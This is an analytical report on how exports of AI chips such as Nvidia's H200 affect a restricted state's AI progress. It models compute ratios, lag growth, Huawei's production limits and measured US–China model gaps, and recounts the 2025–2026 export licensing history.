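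All of these figures for automated research assume that AI does the whole job, and no company has reached that point. By Anthropic's own measure from September, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). AI-driven work took up about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Even with far more automation, a leading company would use only 5% to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments, according to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. With that split, most of a shipment used for automated research would go to experiments.

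A restricted developer also needs a model good enough to do research. If its models trail the leaders' by several months, the leaders can automate research first, and during those months the developer would have only human researchers while the frontier moved faster. If the frontier's pace had doubled, tripling the developer's compute would gain it 3.3 months, half as much as before the speedup.

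## What the gain becomes when both sides keep adding compute

A gain in months applies to the moment the new chips start running. Both sides keep buying chips after that, so an estimate for any later date has to account for growth in both stocks.

### How a one-off shipment loses value

Let C_T(t) be the compute that the restricted state would have at time t without the shipment, and let S be the compute in the shipment. The compute multiple is then:

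k(t) = 1 + S ÷ C_T(t)

China had roughly 2.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Suppose it receives 0.9 million more, which is close to the most that US rules of January 2026 could have allowed, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Then k is 1.45, a gain of 1.7 months in the reference case. If China's other chips grow 2.5-fold over the next year, to 5.0 million, k falls to 1.18 and the gain to 0.8 months. After a second year of growth at the same rate, the gain is 0.3 months.

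The chips still work as well as before, but they are now a small part of a much larger stock. The gain lasts longer in a state that adds chips slowly. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, the shipment would still be worth 1.2 months after one year and 0.8 after two. That state would also fall behind the leaders faster, so a longer-lasting gain doesn't mean the state is in a stronger position.

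The state also keeps any model it trains in the meantime. If the chips let it reach a dangerous capability 1.7 months early, the later decline in k doesn't undo that.

### A license that allows repeated purchases

A permanent license has a different effect, which depends on whether purchases grow. The table again starts with 2.0 million H100e and assumes the state's other chips grow 2.5-fold a year. The first purchase is 0.9 million in every case.

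| Years after first purchase | One shipment only | Same amount every year | Purchases grow 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 months | 1.7 months | 1.7 months |
| 1 | 0.8 months | 1.4 months | 2.3 months |
| 2 | 0.3 months | 0.9 months | 2.5 months |
| 3 | 0.1 months | 0.5 months | 2.5 months |

A fixed annual quota only delays the decline. If purchases grew as fast as the rest of the stock, the gain would stay at about two and a half months. If they grew faster, they would eventually make up most of the stock, and the gain would keep rising.

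A license for a fixed number of chips can provide more compute over time if it covers each new generation. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years, or grew 1.6× a year. A license for one named chip model includes none of that improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change in US policy shrank the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6× to 3.54×. If the limit then stayed fixed, the gap would return to 23.6× in about four years.

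The January rule was more like a one-off shipment than a growing license. It capped China's purchases of each chip at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and IFP expected that cap to grow little as US customers moved to newer chips. Sales stopped sooner than the cap required. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the chips before the halt. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

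In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire considers continuing sales, with exports of 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. McGuire describes the first year's exports as a boost of two to three years, because China couldn't make that much compute in a year until 2028 or 2029. That boost is to chip supply, and the gain in AI progress is much smaller. Adding 3 million H200s (3 million H100e) to a stock of 2.0 million H100e gives a k of 2.5, or 4.2 months. If China's other chips grew to 3 million H100e over the following year, the second year's exports would raise the gain to 5.8 months. Without those exports, it would fall to 3.2 months.

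### When the lag widens and when it narrows

Chips can cut a state's lag on arrival while the lag goes on widening for other reasons. To see how fast it widens, let G_L and G_T be the factors by which the leading and trailing sides' effective compute grows in a year. The lag g is the number of years since the leader was at the trailing side's present level:

E_L(t − g) = E_T(t)

With steady growth on both sides, taking logarithms gives:

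ln E_L(0) + (t − g) × ln G_L = ln E_T(0) + t × ln G_T

Solving for g:

g(t) = g(0) + t × (1 − ln G_T ÷ ln G_L)

The lag therefore changes by 1 − ln G_T ÷ ln G_L years per year. In the table, the leader's chips grow 4.5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold on both sides:

| Yearly growth in the trailing side's chips | G_T | Change in the lag per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | +6.9 months |
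| 1.5× | 4.5 | +5.1 months |
| 2.5× | 7.5 | +2.7 months |
| 4.5× | 13.5 | 0 |
| 6× | 18 | −1.3 months |

If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the lag stays the same, even though the difference in the number of chips keeps increasing. A chart of total chips can therefore make the side with fewer chips appear to be falling much further behind when its lag is stable. For example, if one side has 10 million H100e and the other has 1 million, the difference is 9 million. If both grow 4.5 times in a year, the difference becomes 40.5 million, but the ratio is still ten to one, so the lag is unchanged.

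A trailing side whose compute grows faster than the leader's will catch up, but slowly. A state that starts 10.6 months behind and grows its compute 6× a year would need eight years to catch up.

In the 2.5× row, the one-off shipment of 0.9 million H100e cuts the lag by 1.7 months, but the lag grows back to its old length in a little over five months. The state is still better off than it would have been without the chips. To stop the lag from widening, a license would have to raise the growth rate of the state's whole stock to 4.5× a year.

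### How fast the two sides are growing

The 2.5× in these examples is the current yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide, which doubles about every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 became widely available, growth was about sixfold. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

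The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI's growth rate is near the 4.5× a year in the reference case, but it depends on OpenAI taking a larger share of the world's chips each year, which can't go on forever. If the leaders slowed to 2.5× a year, a state whose chips grew 1.5× a year would fall behind by 3.0 months a year instead of 5.1.

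Without legal chip imports, growth in China's AI compute depends mostly on Huawei. Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100e. Measured in H100e, Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of the estimate. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce. Chinese companies would then add 1.1 million H100e in total, and a stock of 2.0 million would grow to about 1.5 times its size. Smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad would add to that growth.

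### What limits Huawei

The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked in layers beside the processor. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 use HBM made in China. Half the total use slower memory, and the remaining third depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the US restricted it or has obtained through smugglers since. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

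If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That figure isn't comparable with Huawei's 4% share in 2026, because it leaves out foreign HBM and chips with slower memory. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, so Huawei is gaining by that measure. McGuire's forecast, which counts the same kinds of chips in both years, shows Huawei's share falling from 4% in 2026 to 2% in 2027, even though McGuire assumes that Huawei makes far more chips than most analysts expect.

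Smuggling could change the projection, but probably not enough to matter. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could reach 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028 if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provided. That much memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

The more important uncertainty is what happens after 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be 12 to 18 times its 2028 output using Chinese HBM, or growth of 3.5× to 4.2× a year. If China's whole stock grew that fast and the leaders' stock kept growing 4.5× a year, China's lag would widen by only about a month a year or less.

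Huawei also plans to launch faster chips, the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the 960DT, the training version, is three quarters ahead of the earlier schedule. But Huawei admits that it can't make enough chips to meet demand, so an earlier launch adds little compute. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

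Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processing circuits. US controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, can't shrink transistors as far as its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Stacking fits more transistors into the same area. Huawei is trying the technique on phone chips first and plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. By 2031 it wants to match the transistor density of TSMC's coming 1.4-nanometer generation.

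Going from stacked phone chips to stacked AI chips is a large step. By Epoch AI's calculation, a defect rate that leaves 70% of small phone chips usable would leave only 12% of the largest AI chips. A stack needs two good layers, so about half of the phone stacks would work but only 1% of the AI stacks. Nvidia also plans to stack its circuits, probably in 2028 and with denser transistors.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

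These projections assume that Chinese production doesn't depend on US sales. Many supporters of sales reject that assumption. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, and David Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, argue that selling older chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on US technology, especially CUDA, the software used to program Nvidia's chips. On this view, export controls protect Huawei from US competition in China.

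Some Chinese commentators accept the same reasoning and conclude that China shouldn't buy the chips. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by Wang and Delach, describes articles in state-linked media warning that imports would take customers from Chinese chip-makers and make it harder to leave CUDA later. Other commentators want the chips because a shortage of compute slows both training and deployment.

Export controls appear to have moved demand to Chinese suppliers. After Nvidia's H20 exports paused, Huawei became China's largest source of AI compute, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese chips will take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market this year, and finds that the restrictions sped up the drive for self-sufficiency. More use could also improve Huawei's software, since developers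 running large models on its chips find faults that its engineers can fix. However, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

But a larger market share doesn't necessarily mean more chips, since Chinese companies' share rises when imports stop even if their output stays the same. Sales would slow Chinese production only if Huawei lost enough orders to Nvidia that it made fewer chips. That seems unlikely in the next year or two, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill and the shortage is in memory. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if they made nothing else, so demand for processors isn't the main limit either.

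The argument is stronger over a longer period, because a small change in growth can outweigh a shipment. Suppose the shipment of 0.9 million H100e also slows the growth of China's other chips from 2.5× to 2.4× a year. After two years China would have about as much compute as if it had never bought the chips, and after that it would have less. Nobody has measured whether sales have an effect of that size. A single shipment probably wouldn't slow growth for years, though a permanent license might.

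Beijing's policy makes a large effect less likely. The Chinese government has given chip self-sufficiency top priority for many years, according to CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), so the effort didn't begin with US controls. Wang and Delach report subsidies of up to $70 billion and a proposal to require companies to buy Chinese chips with every H200 order. AI Central, a newsletter, reports that customs officers were told to block H200s that Washington had just cleared for sale. A government that limits imports to protect its chip-makers will prevent much of the displacement that supporters of sales hope for.

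The argument also applies to only some of the controls. Refusing to sell finished chips may send customers to Huawei, but controls on memory and manufacturing equipment directly restrict what Huawei can make. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to these memory and equipment controls.

### When one side's chips come from the other's supply

When chip factories are fully booked, an order for China can delay an order for the United States. IFP estimates the loss to US customers from the memory each chip uses. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM and a B200 uses eight of the same kind, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 is 2.3 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, each H200 made for China reduces the compute available to US customers by about 1.7 times (0.75 × 2.3) what China gains.

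Suppose Nvidia makes all 0.9 million H200s in the example from scratch. The United States would then go without about 1.5 million H100e. If it has seven times China's stock, or 14 million H100e, this would set it back by 0.5 months, and China's lag would shrink by 2.2 months instead of 1.7. The United States would lose more compute than China gains but less time, because its stock is so much bigger.

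This is an upper limit because IFP assumes that memory suppliers can't increase production at all, and because US customers would probably receive the missing chips later. IFP found only weak evidence that selling existing inventory to China would take chips from US buyers. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and recorded sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. The evidence was much stronger for new production. When Nvidia paused H200 production in March 2026, it reportedly used the capacity to make Rubin chips for US customers.

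A shortage also weakens one argument for selling chips to China. Huang said in April that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Revenue from China could pay for research that keeps US chips ahead. But Chinese orders add much less revenue than their price suggests if Nvidia could sell the same factory capacity to US customers, and they add the most when they clear unsold stock.

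### When an early gain lasts

A shipment's value declines more slowly if the chips help the state acquire further compute. A company can use them to serve more customers, for instance, and spend the income on more chips. If the extra compute grows by a factor h each year and the rest of the stock by a factor g, then:

k(t) = 1 + (S ÷ C_T(0)) × (h ÷ g)^t

With h at 1, the extra compute doesn't grow and the gain declines as before. If each H100e in the shipment earned enough within a year to buy half of another, h would be 1.5. The gain would then be 1.1 months after one year instead of 0.8, and 0.7 after two instead of 0.3. The gain would stay at 1.7 months only if h equaled g.

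For a state under export controls, h is probably close to 1, because its companies are short of chips rather than money. McGuire makes this point about China's cloud companies, which spend about a seventh as much on data centers as their US competitors, mainly because they can't get the chips. Extra income would let one Chinese company outbid another for Huawei's chips, but it wouldn't give the country more compute until Huawei could make more of them.

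Gains from data and research depend less on further chip purchases. Serving more users produces records of what they ask for and where the model fails, which can improve the next model. The developer also keeps any better algorithms it found using the chips, even after its compute advantage has faded. The gain from these algorithms lasts until other developers find them, or until the developer would have found them anyway.

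The leaders benefit from the same feedback on a larger scale. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, and US companies can spend their income on Nvidia's newest chips. Revenue spent on compute therefore tends to raise G_L more than G_T, so the lag widens faster.

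## Testing the method against the measured US–China gap

If US developers have ten times as much compute as Chinese ones and both use equally good methods, then in the reference case, Chinese models are 10.6 months behind. Most measurements of the actual lag are between four and eight months.

### How analysts measure the lag

Epoch AI's average lag of seven months covers 2023 to about the end of 2025. It found that every frontier model in that period came from the United States, so the lag is the time a Chinese model took to reach a US model's score on the capability index. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed it four months later with 139. OpenAI's o3 reached 147 in April 2025. Eight months later, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max were still at about 145.

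Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* uses a more lenient method to compare open-weight and closed models. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Index scores are uncertain by about three points in either direction, so an open-weight model can count as level with a model that scores higher. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a three-point allowance shortens the lag by about two and a half months, which would account for most of the difference between the four-month lag and the seven months that an eight-point gap implies.

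The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the US frontier, roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). CAISI used item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who take exams of different difficulty. Epoch AI's index uses the same approach, but CAISI fits results on individual tasks instead of average benchmark scores. It gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and assumes that a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of solving any task by the same factor. On its scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in those odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as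 high.

The eight-month figure depends heavily on three of the nine benchmarks: a set of hacking challenges, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites programs in another language. Of the other six, DeepSeek V4 Pro outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on four and came within five percentage points on the other two. Opus 4.6 was only about two months old, and the benchmarks DeepSeek chose also implied a lag of about two months.

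CAISI's evaluation is also open to criticism because it estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks, and because outsiders can't check PortBench, whose tasks are private. But privacy keeps the tasks out of training data, and CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on a science benchmark, which makes a faulty setup less likely.

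In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for another Chinese model. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it matched Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

Estimates of the lag differed most for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. K3's preliminary score of 155.5 on Epoch AI's index put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The ends of each range come from comparing K3 with the US models that scored just above and just below it. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, so its index is better evidence of everyday usefulness than of general ability.

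Commentators were just as divided. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert suggested a gap of three to five months. Dean Ball of OpenAI told The Decoder that K3's coding matched the best public models from the first quarter of the year, which would mean a gap of three and a half to six and a half months.

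K3 was further behind in cybersecurity. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 was tested 41 times on writing attacks against a browser component and never gained full control of a target, while the best US models succeeded in 20 tests on average. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. In October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

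The measured gap for the newest Chinese model also depends on the choice of scale. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched an earlier US model within 93 days on one index. On the Artificial Analysis index, it trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points.

The lag is shortest on the day a record-setting Chinese model is released, then grows by a month each month until another Chinese model beats it. If K3 was five months behind in July and no Chinese model had beaten it by October, the lag in October was eight months.

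### Why a gap of 3% can be a gap of months

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3%, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. It also cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March and called it "effectively closed".

These percentages are compatible with a lag of several months. K3 scored 155.5 on Epoch AI's index, only 2.8% below the 160 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but it was about five months behind. GPT-5 scored only 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out nearly 14 months earlier. The index has no natural zero, so Epoch AI could add 1,000 to every score, which would shrink the gap between K3 and Fable 5 to 0.4% without changing the lag.

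A small difference in score can also mean a large difference in what a model can do. When the index launched, a model scoring five points higher could complete software tasks roughly twice as long, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. If that still holds, K3 can complete tasks a little over half as long as those Fable 5 can.

Percentages of correct answers have a natural zero, but they also have a maximum, so an average that includes many nearly solved benchmarks will make two models look close even if one is much better at hard tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 averaged 96% and 98% on CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, but scored 44% and 78% on PortBench.

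However, measuring the gap in months doesn't always produce a larger estimate. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it.

### The growth rate that the lag implies

The formula for the lag can also run in reverse. If compute is the only difference between the two sides and R is the leaders' compute divided by the followers', then:

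G = R^(12 ÷ lag in months)

If R is 10, an eight-month lag implies that the frontier's effective compute grows 32-fold a year, and a seven-month lag implies 52-fold. The reference case assumes 13.5-fold growth. If physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve 7- to 12-fold a year to reach the higher rates, instead of the reference case's 3-fold.

This is a poor way to measure G because the result is very sensitive to the lag. Across Epoch AI's range of lags, G falls from 1,000 at four months to 7 at 14 months.

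The number of months that new chips buy is less sensitive. Substituting the implied G into the original formula gives:

months bought = lag × ln k ÷ ln R

Tripling compute then gives 3.3 months of progress if the lag is seven months and 3.8 if it is eight, compared with 5.1 in the reference case. The extreme lags of four and 14 months give 1.9 and 6.7 months. An analyst who trusts the measured lag and the compute ratio more than any estimate of algorithmic progress could use this version, but it assumes that compute accounts for the entire lag.

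### What could explain the shorter lag

Faster software progress is the simplest explanation. A rate of 7× to 12× a year includes Ho's best guess of 10×, but it is well above the 3.5× that Mertens and colleagues' results imply for gains shared across developers at the frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached GPT-5's level about eight months later with roughly a seventh of Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute, which works out to 15× to 18× a year. This seems to support a high rate, but it is a catch-up rate, and G depends on the frontier rate.

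Faster software progress also explains the gap only if Chinese developers get new methods almost immediately. With a diffusion lag of three months, algorithms would have to improve 23× to 72× a year to produce a total lag of seven to eight months. With a diffusion lag of six months, the required rate exceeds 2,000× a year, and no estimate of the frontier rate is that high.

Distillation, or training on US models' outputs, could close the difference without faster software. In the reference case, it would need to make Chinese developers 1.8 to 2.2 times as efficient. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the gain.

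The tenfold ratio may also be wrong for the training runs that produced the models. A ratio of 4.6 to 5.7 would give a lag of seven to eight months at the reference rates. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 allow very different ratios:

| US model | Chinese model | Ratio of training compute | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-Max | 4.4 | 6.8 months |
| GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 16 | 12.7 months |
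| Grok 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 119 | 22 months |

Epoch AI labels the estimates for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max speculative. The Grok 4 row is also a poor test because xAI seems to have used its compute inefficiently. In the first row, a smaller ratio could explain the whole difference, but the second row is evidence against that explanation.

The remaining explanations imply that the true lag is longer than the measured one. If Chinese developers tune their models to public benchmarks more than US developers do, the scores overstate the models' ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on the private PortBench it scored 42%, while Opus 4.8 scored 61% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI's and Epoch AI's overall lag estimates also include public benchmarks, so tuning could make them too low. Tuning would have to shorten the measured lag by about three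 months to hide a true lag of 10.6 months.

Unreleased US models have a similar effect. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced it for selected users on April 7. The public got a similarly capable model, Fable 5, on June 9, three and a half months after Anthropic's staff first had access to Mythos Preview. Chinese developers also take time to release finished models, so only the difference between the US and Chinese delays adds to the true lag. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could account for about a month of that difference.

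### Whether changes in chip access changed the lag

The export controls that began in October 2022 should offer a test of the method. If they had held the growth of Chinese developers' compute to 1.5× a year while the leaders' grew 4.5×, the lag would have widened by 5.1 months a year, or about 19 months by July 2026.

Nothing like that happened. These are some of the cases in which a Chinese model reached the level of an earlier US one:

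| US model | Chinese model | Lag | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| o1, December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 months | Epoch AI (preliminary) |

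The lag has moved up and down without a clear trend. The controls may have slowed the growth of Chinese developers' compute less than the rules suggest. Those developers had stockpiles, chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with the rules, smuggled chips and rented capacity abroad. DeepSeek's compute for final training runs grew at least as fast as OpenAI's. It grew a little over twofold a year between V3 and V4, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew 1.6-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

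Another interpretation is that compute matters less to followers than the formula assumes. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels. If followers progress mostly by copying, their lag could stay fairly constant as long as the leaders keep advancing, even if the compute ratio changes. The record of lags can't distinguish this explanation from similar growth rates in both sides' compute.

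The frontier has also sped up, gaining 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with six for models that don't reason before answering. If that acceleration reflects faster growth in effective compute, a fixed compute ratio that once produced a lag of 14 months would now produce a lag of six. The lag could therefore shrink under export controls even if the controls were working.

There are also too few models to detect a modest effect. The five lags in the table have a standard deviation of about 1.6 months. If they are typical, an analyst would need about 15 matches before a policy change and 15 after to reliably detect a shift of 1.7 months, the gain from the shipment of 0.9 million H100e in the earlier example. At the rate in the table, 15 matches would take more than four years, and the US government has changed the rules more often than that.

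Long delays make it hard to link a model to a particular rule. A company may take months to install the chips it buys, then months more to run experiments, train a model and release it. If this takes a year or more, models released in 2026 partly reflect chips that developers obtained in 2024 and 2025. The licensing change of January 2026 might not affect the US–China lag until 2027.

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 may be a better test because it restricts rented capacity, which developers can lose much faster than chips they own. The Business Times reports that Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters. In the meantime, the company released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. But safeguards against distillation had reportedly also helped delay GLM-5.5. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to separate the effect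 of lost compute from the effect of lost access to US models' outputs.

### What the record constrains

A measured lag depends on the compute ratio, the growth of the frontier, the diffusion lag and the benefit of distillation, so it can't determine each of them, but it can rule out some combinations. For example, a tenfold compute ratio, reference growth rates and a six-month diffusion lag would put Chinese models 13.1 months behind. Unless distillation or measurement error explains the difference between that figure and the measured lag, at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

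Many other combinations fit. Each row below changes one assumption in the reference case to produce a measured lag of 7.5 months:

| Explanation | What it requires | Months bought by tripling compute |
|---|---|---|
| Faster software | Algorithms improve 9× a year | 3.6 |
| Distillation that weakens near the teacher | Efficiency doubles | 3.6 |
| Smaller ratio between training runs | 5 to 1 | 5.1 |
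| Benchmark tuning and unreleased US models | True lag of 10.6 months | 5.1 |

The range from 3.6 to 5.1 months is fairly narrow, but it depends on the assumption that compute causes most of the lag. If followers mainly copy the leaders after a fixed delay, tripling their compute could gain them much less time. If all progress acts like extra compute, returns to scale cancel out of the formula, so the lag can't be used to estimate them. Comparing Chinese developers with similar methods but very different numbers of chips would be more informative than another national average, but the companies rarely publish the necessary figures.

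## Nvidia H20 and H200 sales to China, worked through

The US government has allowed Nvidia to sell China two data-center chips, the H20 and the much faster H200. Analysts published detailed forecasts of what large H200 sales would do for Chinese AI. But by November 2026, when Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China, the mainland had received only a small fraction of the chips they had assumed.

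### How the sales opened and closed

Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a license, then said in July that it would grant licenses. But Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) report in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* that Chinese regulators banned H20 purchases that fall. They suggest that Beijing either wanted companies to adopt Chinese chips or wanted leverage to obtain the B30A, a planned half-speed version of Nvidia's flagship B300. The Trump administration decided in November 2025 not to export the B30A.

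On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Competition from Huawei was one reported reason. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, US officials had concluded that Huawei could make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips of all kinds that year.

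The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the formal rule on January 13, 2026. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) requires an exporter to show that the sale won't reduce the production capacity available to US customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent tester in the United States has checked the chips. According to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, the exporter also has to certify that the number of chips it is selling to China is less than half the number of the same model it has sold in the United States since launch. A separate 25% tariff applied when the chips passed through the United States on their way to China.

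The rule also limited the chips' speed. US export rules measure this by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives the limit as 21,000. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and the B30A would have had 30,000, so the rule allowed the H200 but not the B30A.

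Beijing then held up the H200 too. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers by May, but in mid-July a US official told Congress that very few chips had shipped. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, published in August, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Their US licenses allowed up to 100,000 each, but Chinese regulators wanted most of those kept in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power to run them. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

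That month the United States also restricted the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. BIS (2026) announced the rule on November 15, and it took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP of capacity, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That threshold equals only about 760 H100s. Data centers that already provide such access have 90 days to get a license.

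Nvidia announced on November 17 that it was no longer shipping H200s to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne.

### How the chips compare

The H20 and H200 differ much more in arithmetic speed than in memory bandwidth:

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Approximate price | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
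| H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | $11,500 | $77,000 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 4.8 | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| B30A (never sold) | 1.25 | 4.0 | $22,500 | $18,000 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 8.0 | $53,000 | $21,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 3.2 | $30,000 | $39,000 |

The prices are rough and come from different dates. The H200 price of $27,000 is what Chinese buyers were reportedly offered, while the Institute for Progress found US online prices of $30,000 to $34,000. The 910C's price is implied by Adamson and colleagues' calculation that the B30A would deliver 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as the 910C.

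The H20 is a very expensive way to buy arithmetic, but it offers about twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H200.

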